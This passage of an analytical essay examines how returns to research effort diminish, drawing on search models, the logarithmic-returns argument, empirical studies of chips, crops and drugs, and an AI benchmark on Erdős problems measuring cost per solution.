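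Wu first solves the case where the solver knows the problem's difficulty, so failure is evidence only against the current approach. The solver works on each approach up to a fixed limit, then starts a new one and never returns to the old one. At the limit, a little more work on the old approach is worth exactly as much as switching to a new one. The limit is higher if new approaches take more resources to start, and lower if valid approaches succeed quickly, because a few failures are then stronger evidence of a flaw.

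When the difficulty is unknown, failure on a second approach should also raise the solver's confidence in the first. The second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and on a hard problem an early failure is weaker evidence that the first approach was flawed. Wu proves that the limit should therefore rise with each new approach, and that the solver should return to approaches they had set aside.

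Wu illustrates this with an example in which each approach has a 75% chance of being valid and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach succeeds at a rate of 2 per unit of time on an easy problem and 1 on a hard one. The discount rate is 1, and a new approach costs 0.1. For someone who discounts at 5% a year, one unit of time is twenty years, so a valid approach to an easy problem takes ten years on average to succeed.

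In the table, the first three switching times are Wu's, and the other figures follow from his formulas.

| Time | What the solver works on | Chance that the problem is hard, at the start | Success rate, from start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.06 | Approach 1 | 50% | 1.13 to 0.52 |
| 1.06 to 2.12 | Approach 2 | 60% | 1.05 to 0.52 |
| 2.12 to 2.25 | Approaches 1 and 2, half each | 69% | 0.52 to 0.49 |
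| 2.25 to about 3.38 | Approach 3 | 69% | 0.98 to 0.49 |

If the solver knew that the problem was easy, they would leave each approach after about 0.79 units of effort, and if they knew it was hard, after about 1.53. The first limit, 1.06, lies between the two. By time 2.12 both approaches have had 1.06 units, but the solver gives each about 0.065 units more before starting a third, because the expected success rate of a new approach has fallen more than that of the old ones. While the solver works on approach 2, the chance that approach 1 is valid rises from 41% to 43%. This almost makes up for the greater chance that the problem is hard, so approach 1's expected rate hardly changes, while that of a new approach falls from 1.05 to 0.98.

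Two steps lead to the general result. The solver always works on whichever approaches have had the least effort, because past failure is a bad sign about an approach whether the problem is easy or hard. That leaves only the question of when to pay for a new one. With n approaches already in hand, the limit K is the smallest solution of

(1 − δ) × S_E(K)^n × φ_E(K) + δ × S_H(K)^n × φ_H(K) = 0.

Here δ is the initial probability that the problem is hard, S_E(K) and S_H(K) are the probabilities that K units of effort on one approach would fail if the problem were easy or hard, and φ_E and φ_H are the gains in each case from working slightly longer before starting a new approach. When K is between the limits for a problem known to be easy and one known to be hard, working longer is a loss if the problem is easy and a gain if it is hard. Failure is always more likely on a hard problem, so as n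 grows with each failed approach, the hard case carries more weight and the gain and loss balance at a higher K. In the example, the limit is about 1.13 before starting the third approach and 1.21 before the fourth, and it keeps rising towards 1.53.

The success rate in the table roughly halves while the solver works on an approach and jumps back up when a new one begins, so it doesn't follow k/(b + z) or any other smooth curve. At time 2.25, the next hour of work is worth about twice as much on a new approach as on an old one, though the new approach costs a tenth of the prize to create. A funder who looks only at the total spent on a problem would miss this difference.

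### Whether the search ever stops

Under the gamma belief, the expected return on further work keeps shrinking towards zero, because the belief allows success rates arbitrarily close to zero and continued failure can keep lowering the estimate. In Wu's example the return levels off. Even a solver who is almost certain that the problem is hard gets about a 59% chance of success from each new approach, because the rate for a valid approach can't be below 1 and the solver can always try another approach with a 75% chance of being valid.

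More surprisingly, Wu's solver never stops seeking new approaches, even when a problem known to be hard would not be worth starting. If the hard rate were 0.1 instead of 1, an approach to a problem known to be hard would be worth about 0.07, less than its cost. The solver would still continue, because enough failure on an approach shows that the approach is flawed, and a flawed approach fails on easy and hard problems alike. With a hard rate of 1 and a single approach, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 60% after about 1.1 units of failed effort, then falls to 53% after 3 units and almost 50% after 5. After enough failure, the solver returns to nearly their original opinion, which made them willing to seek an approach in the first place.

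This no longer holds if "hard" means impossible. Every approach to an impossible problem fails, valid or not, so each failed approach permanently lowers the solver's confidence that the problem can be solved. In the example, the solver could work on one approach for so long that it would almost certainly have succeeded if it were valid and the problem easy. If it still failed, the chance of impossibility would rise from 50% to 80%. A second such failure would raise it to 94%. A third approach would then be worth at most 0.03 and cost 0.1. Wu shows that the solver creates only a limited number of approaches in this case and then keeps working on existing ones.

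Keller and colleagues' company gives up for a related reason, since a bad site never yields anything and there is no second site to try. But the company also has a better use for its effort, while Wu's solver has no alternative and loses nothing by working except the cost of new approaches and the delay. In the original example, the whole problem is worth about 0.43 to a solver who knows that it is easy and about 0.28 to one who knows that it is hard. If an alternative were worth 0.30, the solver would leave after enough failures and have no reason to return. Wu's result therefore supports persistence much more for someone whose time is committed to one problem than for a foundation that could put its next grant into another field.

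### Separate funders and unequal approaches

Wu also considers an investor who pays an entrepreneur to solve the problem but can't see which approaches the entrepreneur is using. The investor offers a share of the prize. Since the entrepreneur bears the whole cost of each new approach and receives only part of the benefit, they try too few approaches and spend too long on each.

If the investor and the entrepreneur both know how difficult the problem is, the best contract of the kind Wu analyses gives the entrepreneur a share that falls over time. Early exploration is worth the most because a new approach can be used in all later work. If the difficulty is unknown, failure discourages the entrepreneur, and the investor may have to raise the share to keep them exploring. Together, these two effects can make the share fall, rise and fall again. The results don't cover contracts with deadlines,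 which are common in real grants.

The model also treats all untried approaches as equally promising. Wu thinks this is reasonable for work such as drug screening, where researchers test thousands of compounds with little idea which will work. It poorly describes most mathematics or engineering, where people can see that some ideas are better than others. A solver who could see these differences would start with the most promising approach and divide effort to keep the current chance of success equal across approaches, rather than the amount of past work.

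Solvers would then sometimes return to old approaches even if they knew exactly how hard the problem was, because the untried ones would be getting worse. Wu's survey of earlier work also mentions a model in which a deadline has the same effect. So when a research group returns to an idea it had dropped, that is only weak evidence that the group has changed its mind about how hard the problem is.

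Wu shows that the main result survives if success rates vary from one approach to another, provided harder problems call for more patience with each approach. The model still leaves out partial progress. A failed approach yields only the knowledge that it failed, and the work never makes the rest of the problem easier or harder. Real failures often produce a useful tool, or a proof that a whole class of methods can't succeed. In those cases the next approach may be better than the last, and a funder who counted only the failures would be too pessimistic.

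## Why returns fall across a field of many problems

In a field of many all-or-nothing problems, each solution adds one step to the total benefit. Returns fall faster when the amount of spending between steps grows faster.

In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt argued that the total benefit from such a field grows roughly with the logarithm of z, the resources invested so far. Each doubling of resources then adds about the same benefit, and the marginal return is proportional to 1/z. His examples were research fields, campaigns for a range of related policy changes, and successive improvements in an industry. He calls this a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, as a good first approximation.

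The argument holds only for a field of one-off problems that aren't too similar, with difficulties spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude. A problem's benefit must not depend strongly on its difficulty, and no single discovery can be worth far more than the next most valuable one.

### Three ways to choose problems

In the simplest case, people solve the easiest problem in a field first, whatever it is worth. Suppose the field has ten problems that cost between $1 million and $10 million each, ten between $10 million and $100 million, and ten between $100 million and $1 billion, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The first ten cost about $39 million together, the next ten $390 million and the last ten $3.9 billion. If the average benefit is the same in each group, each group costs ten times as much as the one before for the same total benefit.

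How fast returns fall depends on the assumption about how benefits vary with difficulty. If problems ten times as hard were worth ten times as much, returns would not fall at all. If they were worth four times as much, the marginal return would fall by a factor of only 2.5 for each tenfold rise in spending. Cotton-Barratt notes that the simplest breakthroughs sometimes bring the biggest benefits, in which case returns would fall faster than 1/z.

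People who knew the benefit and difficulty of every problem would start with those that had the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. Suppose difficulties span four orders of magnitude and benefits span one, each evenly on a logarithmic scale. The ratios then span five orders of magnitude, and across the middle three, each tenfold range of ratios contains the same number of problems with the same mix of benefits. Each successively lower range therefore brings the same total benefit but takes ten times the resources, so returns are again logarithmic. This middle stretch shrinks as benefits become more widely spread, and it disappears if they vary as much as difficulties do.

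People who knew nothing about the problems might work on all of them at once, dividing resources equally. Cotton-Barratt calls this "naive problem selection". The easiest problem is still solved first, but at any moment much of the effort goes into problems that are far from solved. If difficulties rise by a constant percentage from one problem to the next, the extra work needed on each unsolved problem also rises by that percentage from one solution to the next. Returns are therefore close to logarithmic as long as the number of unsolved problems doesn't change much. Cotton-Barratt expects real fields to lie somewhere between full knowledge and none.

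The parallel rule, which gives every problem an equal share of effort, is a sensible response to not knowing how hard the problems are, provided that switching between them takes little effort. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial on decisions under uncertainty, treats a similar choice as one of scheduling jobs on a single machine. If the scheduler knows how long each job will take, working on the job with the least time remaining minimises the average wait. If it knows only a probability distribution, the best choice is the job with the lowest ratio of expected work to the chance of finishing, which depends on the work the job has already received. *Tabular and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Gittins Index* (2024) notes that when a job's success rate falls with the work already done, the known best policy is to give every job equal turns. Most plausible beliefs about a problem's difficulty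 imply a falling rate.

Cotton-Barratt also conjectures that people who know the problems' benefits but not their difficulties should work on all of them in parallel, with resources in proportion to each problem's benefit. This follows if each problem has a success rate of *a*/*z*, with the same *a*. The next unit of work on a problem worth *b* then has an expected return of *b* × *a*/*z*. Keeping that return equal across problems means giving twice as much work to a problem worth twice as much.

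### A field of 100 problems

Cotton-Barratt tested the parallel rule on an invented field of 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit of work, and each one after that takes 5% more than the last, so the hardest takes 125. He gives the total as 2,484 units, which appears to leave out the hardest problem. All 100 add up to about 2,610. The correction doesn't affect his comparison of marginal returns.

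Because the benefits are equal, "easiest first" and "best ratio first" are the same rule here.

| Total work | Solved, easiest first | Work for the next solution | Solved, in parallel | Work for the next solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 units | 49 | 10.9 | 16 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 units | 80 | 49.6 | 58 | 33.9 |
| 2,000 units | 94 | 98.1 | 81 | 47.1 |

From 200 to 1,000 units, the marginal return would fall to a fifth of its earlier level if returns were exactly logarithmic. It falls to 22% when the easiest problems are tackled first and to 26% when problems are tackled in parallel. From 1,000 to 2,000 units, logarithmic returns would mean a fall of half. The marginal return falls by almost exactly half in the easiest-first case, but only by a factor of 1.4 in the parallel case.

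The parallel return holds up, and even rises at the end, because the work is split among fewer and fewer unsolved problems. The work needed for the next solution peaks at about 47 units, when roughly 80 problems are solved, and then drops to 6 for the last problem, which has already received 119 of the 125 units it needs. When Cotton-Barratt extended the field to 200 problems at the same spacing, the parallel return fell by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, close to what the logarithmic rule predicts.

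He suspects that the slower fall comes mostly from assuming a fixed list of problems. That assumption might fit the classification of finite simple groups, in which mathematicians set out to list every basic building block of one kind of algebraic structure. He thinks that in most fields people address more questions as the work goes on, so effort doesn't become concentrated on the few that remain unsolved.

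The table also shows that a less well-run field can have a higher marginal return. After 1,000 units of work, the parallel field has 22 fewer solutions than the easiest-first field, but its next unit is worth almost 50% more because it still has easy problems that are nearly solved.

### When returns follow a power law instead

The logarithm holds only if each tenfold range of difficulty contains about as many problems as the one below it. A different spread gives a different curve. The Effective Altruism Forum post *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives the curve for a funder who always takes the best remaining opportunity.

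Let q be the benefit per dollar of an opportunity, and suppose the amount of money that a funder can spend at around q is proportional to q^p, where p is less than −1. Adding up everything at q or better gives a total proportional to q^(p+1). A funder who has worked down from the top to q has therefore spent a total z of that size, and solving for q gives

marginal return proportional to 1/z^η, where η = 1/(−p − 1).

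Economists call this pattern isoelastic, because each 1% rise in total spending lowers the marginal return by about η%, however much has already been spent. Returns are logarithmic when η is 1 and p is −2. Cotton-Barratt's 100 problems fit that case because an opportunity with a tenth of the benefit per dollar costs ten times as much, so each tenfold range of benefit per dollar has room for ten times as much spending as the range above it.

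If each tenfold range of difficulty held ten times as many equally valuable problems as the range below, η would be 0.5. Doubling total spending would then reduce the marginal return by 29% rather than 50%. Fields with many moderately good opportunities should have a low η, because a funder can spend a lot more before having to accept much worse ones.

The choice of η has large practical effects. According to the post, the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) modelled GiveWell's returns in 2021 with an η of 0.375, but tends to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic (η = 1) by default. If total spending rises tenfold, the marginal return falls to 42% of its old level with an η of 0.375 and to 10% with an η of 1, so a funder who used the wrong value could misjudge the marginal return by a factor of about four.

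In the comments on the post, Cotton-Barratt said he was still drawn to the log-uniform model for how hard important breakthroughs are to find. But he thought a Pareto distribution might suit opportunities to fund research, because a funder who advertises money can find plenty of mediocre research to spend it on. He added that if other funders have taken all the best opportunities, the top remaining ones will be about equally good. Returns would then be nearly flat for a while, which neither curve predicts.

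Power laws also appear when researchers can't choose what they find. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) studies balls thrown at random into boxes, some of which are much easier to hit than others. The number of different boxes hit always grows more slowly than the number of balls, but its growth can otherwise be "fairly arbitrary". Roughly, n throws hit most of the boxes whose chance of being hit on each throw is above 1/n, and few of the others. If each box is 5% less likely to be hit than the one before, the number of boxes hit grows logarithmically with the number of throws.

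Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, apply the same mathematics to AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, check them and train on the ones that pass. They assume that the chance of finding the jth most accessible discovery is proportional to 1/j^α, with α above 1. The work needed for D distinct discoveries then grows as D^α, and the work needed for the next one grows as D^(α−1). If α is 2, ten times as many discoveries take a hundred times the work. Returns fall more slowly than the logarithmic law predicts, because there are many more obscure discoveries for each accessible one.

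Avestimehr and colleagues point out that when checks are imperfect, errors make up a larger share of accepted results as genuine discoveries become rarer. This applies to human researchers too, since their checks are also imperfect. Suppose half of all candidates are wrong and the checks let through 1% of those. There are then 5 errors for every 100 discoveries when one candidate in ten is a new and genuine discovery, but 100 errors for every 100 discoveries when only one in 200 is. So the true return can fall faster than the count of accepted results suggests, unless checking improves as discoveries become rarer.

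### Search trees and repeated attempts

The essay *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* derives logarithmic returns without using a list of problems. It considers how much a plan improves when someone thinks about it for longer without gathering new data. If there are ten options at each step, looking three steps ahead means considering 1,000 plans, and looking four steps ahead means considering 10,000. If each additional step of foresight improves the plan by the same amount, then each tenfold increase in thinking produces the same improvement.

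Good judgement about which branches to ignore helps, but doesn't change the shape of the curve. A planner who can narrow ten options to three at each step can look a little over six steps ahead by considering 1,000 plans, and about two steps further by considering 10,000.

The argument could fail where it assumes that each further step of foresight brings the same gain. If each step were worth twice the one before, the benefit would grow roughly as the 0.3 power of the number of plans considered, so each tenfold increase in effort would double it. The essay leaves open when gains reliably grow this way.

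Sometimes only the best result counts, as when several teams design a device and everyone adopts one version. The essay proves that the expected quality of the best of k independent attempts grows at most logarithmically with k, unless very good results are much more common than under a bell curve. If quality follows a bell curve, growth is slower still. The best of 100 attempts is on average no more than 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 no more than 4.3. If quality is heavy-tailed, the expected best can grow faster than logarithmically, but only if people can tell which attempt is best before they commit to it.

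In another of the essay's models, lines of inquiry take equal effort but differ in promise by orders of magnitude. If the first is worth 1, the second 0.1, the third 0.01 and so on, the total never exceeds about 1.11, so returns diminish much faster than logarithmically. Cotton-Barratt's result requires problems to vary widely in the effort they take, not in their value. The essay concedes that its model largely assumes the conclusion, since diminishing returns follow directly from ranking inquiries in this way. The same criticism applies in part to the law of logarithmic returns, because that law depends mostly on an even spread of difficulties, and the argument gives only a general reason to expect one.

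How returns fall also depends on the unit of output. Each doubling of work in the 100-problem field yields about 14 solutions. If each solution made some product 1% cheaper, each doubling would cut the product's cost by about 13%. The cost would therefore follow a power law in work, even though the number of solutions grows logarithmically.

### Where the logarithmic rule fails

Even in Cotton-Barratt's example, the rule holds only in the middle period of work on the field. A logarithmic curve fitted to that period and extended backwards predicts no solutions after 20 units of work, but researchers who took the easiest problems first would have solved 14 by then. Extended forwards past 2,610 units, it predicts 14 more solutions from the next doubling of work, although no problems are left to solve. This agrees with his remark that returns may be higher than the law predicts early in a field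 and lower late in one.

The formula 1/z also can't hold down to zero, because the benefit of the first dollar would then be infinite, as a commenter on the Pareto post observed. In the example, the first unit of work solves one problem, and the return from working easiest-first takes about 20 units to halve. A funder looking at a new field therefore needs some idea of how easy its easiest problems are, which low past spending doesn't show.

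The model for a field of many problems also fails when one discovery dominates the field's value. If one of the 100 problems were worth 1,000 times as much as each of the others, it would account for 91% of the total value, and returns would depend mostly on when researchers solved it. Cotton-Barratt suggests using the model for a single problem in such a case, or a hybrid of the two models.

The assumption of a fixed list of problems is probably the hardest to defend. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021) models questions as points on a line, where neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. Each discovery improves people's guesses about the questions around it, which changes both what those answers are worth and how hard they are to find. The paper gives the example of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, whose development "took all of one weekend" because the relevant proteins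 resembled ones researchers already understood. That weekend would look extremely productive if measured alone, but researchers had already done much of the work in making earlier discoveries.

In one model, answering a question far from existing knowledge has little immediate benefit because the result is too isolated to improve many guesses. A patient funder may still find it worthwhile when research costs are moderate, since later researchers can work more productively on the questions in between. The marginal return on such a project therefore depends on whether the funder counts the later work it makes possible.

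A small change to the 100-problem example shows how much these spillovers could matter. Suppose each solution makes all the remaining problems 2% easier. Solving all 100 in order then takes about 570 units instead of 2,610, and each doubling of work brings about 24 solutions instead of 14. If each solution made the rest 5% easier, that would slightly more than cancel the rise in difficulty from one problem to the next, and returns would not fall. Whether returns fall across a field therefore depends on whether using up the easy problems raises difficulty faster than each solution lowers it.

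Adding researchers can also slow each one down, however many good problems remain. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models researchers who must absorb other people's results before they can advance the frontier, and a faster frontier gives them more to absorb. In the model, the frontier's speed is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many people only double it. 100 researchers working for four years therefore get twice as far as 400 working for one, though both groups do 400 person-years of work. A single total for z treats the two as equal, so a rapid expansion may achieve less than the logarithmic law predicts for the same money.

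## What measurements of research output show

If a field has logarithmic returns and its resources grow by a constant percentage each year, it should make about the same number of discoveries every year. As Cotton-Barratt recounts, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that science made "first rate" discoveries at a steady pace while its resources grew exponentially, and deduced that returns were logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt reached the same law from his model of easy and hard problems before he came across Rescher's work.

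The deduction is short. Suppose total resources after t years are z = z₀ × e^(gt), and the field makes c discoveries a year. Then

total discoveries = (c/g) × ln(z/z₀).

Cotton-Barratt uses the same reasoning to estimate the value of medical research. If funding grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, every 3% increase in total resources adds 0.6 months. Doubling those resources would take 23 years and add about 14 months. The estimate assumes that research caused the whole rise, although higher incomes or less smoking could account for part of it.

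A larger difficulty is that resources and calendar time rise together, so a steady pace of discovery has two possible explanations. Under the logarithmic law, extra spending uses up easy problems. Alternatively, discoveries may become more expensive each year regardless of spending, for example because of stricter regulation. If that increase were 10% a year, a field whose spending also grew by 10% a year would make discoveries at a steady pace. The two explanations predict different results if funders then freeze the budget. After long growth at 10%, total past spending is about ten times the annual budget, so under the logarithmic law the yearly number of discoveries halves after ten years of the freeze. If costs rise with time instead, it falls to 39% of its starting level. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, agree with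 Rescher that the pace is steady, but this fits both explanations.

Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested Rescher's logarithmic law on 19th-century mathematics and physics. He compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of people working in each discipline. The law held except in the early phases, where a square-root law fitted better. Under a square-root law, a hundredfold rise in contributors cuts the marginal return to a tenth, compared with a hundredth under the logarithmic law. In later phases, the yield of first-rate contributors fluctuated considerably instead of following a straight line.

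The result also depends on what counts as output. Wagner-Döbler found constant or increasing returns for new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics. He also found that output grows more slowly when the standard of quality is higher. For example, if the number of good papers is proportional to the square root of the number of all papers, and the total grows by 6% a year, the number of good papers grows by about 3% a year. Both numbers grow exponentially, even if the number of outstanding discoveries each year stays level.

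### Chips, crops and medicine

The best-known modern measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They define research productivity through the equation

growth rate of output = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

As the OECD explains, the effective number of researchers is research spending divided by scientists' wages. It is the number of scientists the budget could employ if it paid for nothing else. If output keeps growing at 2% a year while this number doubles, research productivity has halved.

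Their leading example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Crop yields grew by an average of 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between 6-fold and 24-fold. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) reads the same data as showing steady growth of about 1% for soybeans but a declining rate of around 3% for corn.

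In medicine, the economists measured the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease per publication or clinical trial. This ratio rose at first, then fell from around the mid-1980s. Across the whole US economy, research effort has risen 20-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so growth per unit of research has fallen more steeply than in the logarithmic pattern.

| | Rise in research effort | Growth in output | Change in output per doubling of effort |
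|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Doubling every two years | About 36-fold |
| Crop yields, 1969–2009 | 6-fold to 24-fold | 1.5% a year | Up 14% to 26% |

If output is measured in percentage gains, both rows fit logarithmic returns, because within each row every doubling of effort came with a similar percentage gain. But that gain is much larger in one row than in the other, so the 18-fold fall in research productivity is a poor measure of how useful chip research was.

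### Objections to the measure

The economists' count of effective researchers depends on how they adjust spending for rising wages. This is a minor concern, because the blog Nintil repeated the chip calculation with consumer prices instead and got the same result.

The choice of a percentage growth rate matters more. A commentator in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepted that ideas had become harder to find by that standard, but asked why it should be the benchmark. Crop yields rose by about 81% over the forty years, so a 1.5% gain at the end added 81% more grain per hectare than a 1.5% gain did at the start. Measured in grain, the return per unit of research fell by a factor of 3 to 13, compared with 6 to 24 when measured in percentage growth.

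Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, also reject the percentage standard, drawing mainly on evidence from US agriculture. They further object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the number of researchers that year, though research builds up a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many years. If research effort grew at a steady rate, comparing each year's output with the effort of ten years earlier would change the level of research productivity but not its rate of decline. If effort grew unevenly, allowing for the delay could change the trend too.

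Knowledge can also depreciate. When a pest overcomes a crop's resistance, breeders have to do new research just to maintain the yield. This research is valuable because yields would otherwise have fallen, but a measure based on growth does not count that benefit.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) measures ideas by counting patents instead of inferring them from growth. It finds that, among US firms, average patents per unit of research input have risen and patents respond to research spending at least as strongly as before. According to Asterisk's account of the 2025 version, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending rose by 50% after 1977, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the ratio may not have risen at all. The number of patents per dollar tripled for "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier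 patents but resembles that of later ones.

Fort and colleagues conclude that firms still produce ideas as readily as before, but growth has slowed for other reasons. One possible reason, suggested in Asterisk, is that better firms now find it harder to take market share from worse ones. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell describes another possibility, from work by James Bessen and a co-author. More research may now go into taking customers from existing products, since the winner can earn billions from a service only slightly better than the one it replaces. Trammell wasn't sure the argument was entirely right.

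Patent counts are also an imperfect measure, because firms may file more patents for legal protection without having more ideas. The breakthrough count partly addresses this, but similar wording in later patents is only indirect evidence that their inventors used an earlier idea. A funder who wants higher crop yields should still care about the fall in growth per researcher, whichever explanation is right. But if farmers aren't adopting good new seeds, the next dollar may do more good in persuading them than in breeding another variety.

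### The same record as a logarithm or an exponential

Chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, a total increase of about three million times. Progress was steady if measured in doublings, even as research effort grew 18-fold, which is the logarithmic pattern. It was exponential if measured in transistors, and the number of transistors added to a chip per researcher per year rose about 165,000-fold.

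Both calculations are correct. Cotton-Barratt reconciles Moore's law with the logarithmic law by assuming that improvements multiply, as in the earlier example of a product that became 1% cheaper with each solution. On this view, Moore's law and the rising cost of new drugs come from the same mechanism, although one looks like rapid progress and the other like stagnation.

To find the marginal return, a funder has to decide how much a doubling is worth. If twice as many transistors give users twice the benefit, the later doublings were far more valuable and the return to chip research rose. If each doubling brings users the same benefit, the return fell. For risks, the funder similarly has to choose whether to value reductions by the proportion or by the number of percentage points they remove. Cutting an annual risk from 8% to 4% prevents four times as many expected disasters as cutting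 it from 2% to 1%, although both cuts halve the risk.

### Drug approvals per dollar

New drugs are simpler to count. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, an inflation-adjusted fall of around 80-fold. Cotton-Barratt notes that cumulative approvals grew roughly linearly while spending grew exponentially. This is consistent with Scannell's finding, because if yearly approvals stay level and spending doubles every nine years, approvals per dollar halve every nine years.

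The logarithmic law therefore predicts this pattern, but so do other explanations. Scannell and colleagues discussed stricter regulators and what they called the "better than the Beatles" problem. Old drugs stay on the market and become cheap, so a new one has to improve on everything already available. An approval in 2010 may have required a better drug than one in 1960, and a simple count of approvals doesn't measure that difference.

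The decline later stopped. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues reported that approvals per dollar had begun to rise after about 2010. One explanation they discussed was better genetic evidence about which biological targets cause disease. The rise is compatible with the idea that easy problems run out, since new tools can make the remaining ones easier. But a funder who had extrapolated the sixty-year trend would have been too pessimistic about the next decade.

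### The effect of an extra grant

To isolate the effect of one more grant, researchers need to compare similar projects that did and didn't receive money for reasons unrelated to their quality, rather than track a field's average output over time. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most of the country's public medical research, make this comparison possible because they score grant applications and mostly fund them in order of score until the money runs out. Applications just above and just below the funding cutoff are of similar quality.

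Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this funding line in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011). They found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7%. On those figures, a scientist who narrowly missed the grant still published about 14 papers in that time.

Jacob and Lefgren suggested that many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. If so, $1.7 million per paper overstates what an extra paper costs the whole field. When an applicant who loses an NIH grant wins money from a foundation, another scientist may miss out on that money, and the comparison doesn't count the papers that scientist would have written. The study measures the effect of winning on individual applicants, so it doesn't show what a larger budget would do for medicine.

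Pierre Azoulay and colleagues came closer to answering that second question in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019). They used quirks in NIH rules that gave some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million led to two to three more patents by private firms, or roughly one per $4 million. They linked patents to the research they drew on, including work in other disease areas, so they captured benefits that a study of individual scientists would miss.

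These studies give much better evidence about the effect of extra money than any trend does, but each estimates the slope of the curve at only one level of funding. To test the logarithmic law, researchers would need to check whether the slope halves when total past spending doubles. Comparing two decades would again confuse the effect of spending with the effect of time, and comparing two diseases would confuse it with differences in how hard the diseases are to treat.

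### How widely difficulty varies

The theoretical argument for logarithmic returns assumes that the difficulty of problems spans several orders of magnitude. Solved problems provide some direct evidence about this spread. Kang and colleagues list conjectures proved since 1960, including the Adams conjecture, which took 8 years to prove, and the Heawood conjecture, which took 78.

The larger collection from Hisano and Sornette allows a rough estimate of the whole range. Under the constant 1% yearly chance of a solution that fits most of their data, 5% of conjectures would be solved within about 5 years and 5% would stay open for more than 300, a 60-fold spread. The spread in work could be much wider. If the effort on each conjecture grew by 2% a year, the first 300 years would include about 3,700 times as much work as the first 5. A spread that wide would be enough for Cotton-Barratt's argument,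 while a 60-fold spread would be marginal. We can't tell from the dates alone which is closer to the true spread, and the 300-year figure extrapolates well beyond most of the data.

Hisano and Sornette found that the cumulative number of solved conjectures in Wikipedia's list grew by about 3.5% a year between 1850 and 2000, faster than the number posed. This doesn't match Rescher's steady pace. The growth could reflect more mathematicians, better methods, or which conjectures Wikipedia's editors chose to list.

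Forecasts from such data can be too high if they leave out unsolved problems or ignore how long a problem has already gone unsolved. A *New Scientist* article in 2010 used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024, which no one did. The problem concerns whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Readers objected that the estimate left out unsolved problems. Hisano and Sornette included them and got 41%. That figure matches the chance that a conjecture posed in 1971, when P versus NP was, would be settled within 53 years. But P versus NP had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years when they wrote, and a constant 1% chance per year gives only 11% for the remaining twelve.

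### Sixty-eight open problems at a fixed price

A recent experiment measured cost directly. Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician, posed hundreds of problems that vary widely in difficulty. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI models one attempt at each of 68 of these problems, all open in August 2026. (Thomas Bloom is a mathematician who was not involved in the study of chips and crops.) Each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours, and the model had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

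The run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets, raised its total to five solutions and the total cost to over $220,000. The last three solutions therefore cost around $67,000 each, more than six times as much as each of the first two.

The return appears to diminish, but two points can't determine the shape of the curve. A logarithmic curve through them predicts about 8 solutions after another tenfold rise in spending, while a power law predicts 12. The first point is also very uncertain. If the 68 problems were a random sample, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4% to 10%, and therefore with an average cost per solution of about $3,000 to $80,000.

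Even the count of two depends on a correction to the costs. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom first calculated its costs at an older model's rates, which were about half the real ones. Attempts that reached the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, which dates from 1931, but that attempt actually cost $405, which was over the limit, so they excluded it from the score.

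The additional attempts weren't designed to trace a cost curve either. Budgets and software varied, and some problems received more attempts than others. Astra made 172 attempts on 56 of the problems it never solved. Its 14 successful attempts, including repeat solutions of the same problem, cost about $4,600 in total, and around 98% of the money went on failed attempts. The average cost of a solution depended heavily on how long the researchers kept trying problems that Astra couldn't solve.

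The repeat solutions also show how much luck matters. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271. It solved the 1931 problem in two of four attempts, once for $405 and once for $1,384. The threshold model assigns each problem a single difficulty figure, which would not account for this variation between Astra's attempts at the same problem.

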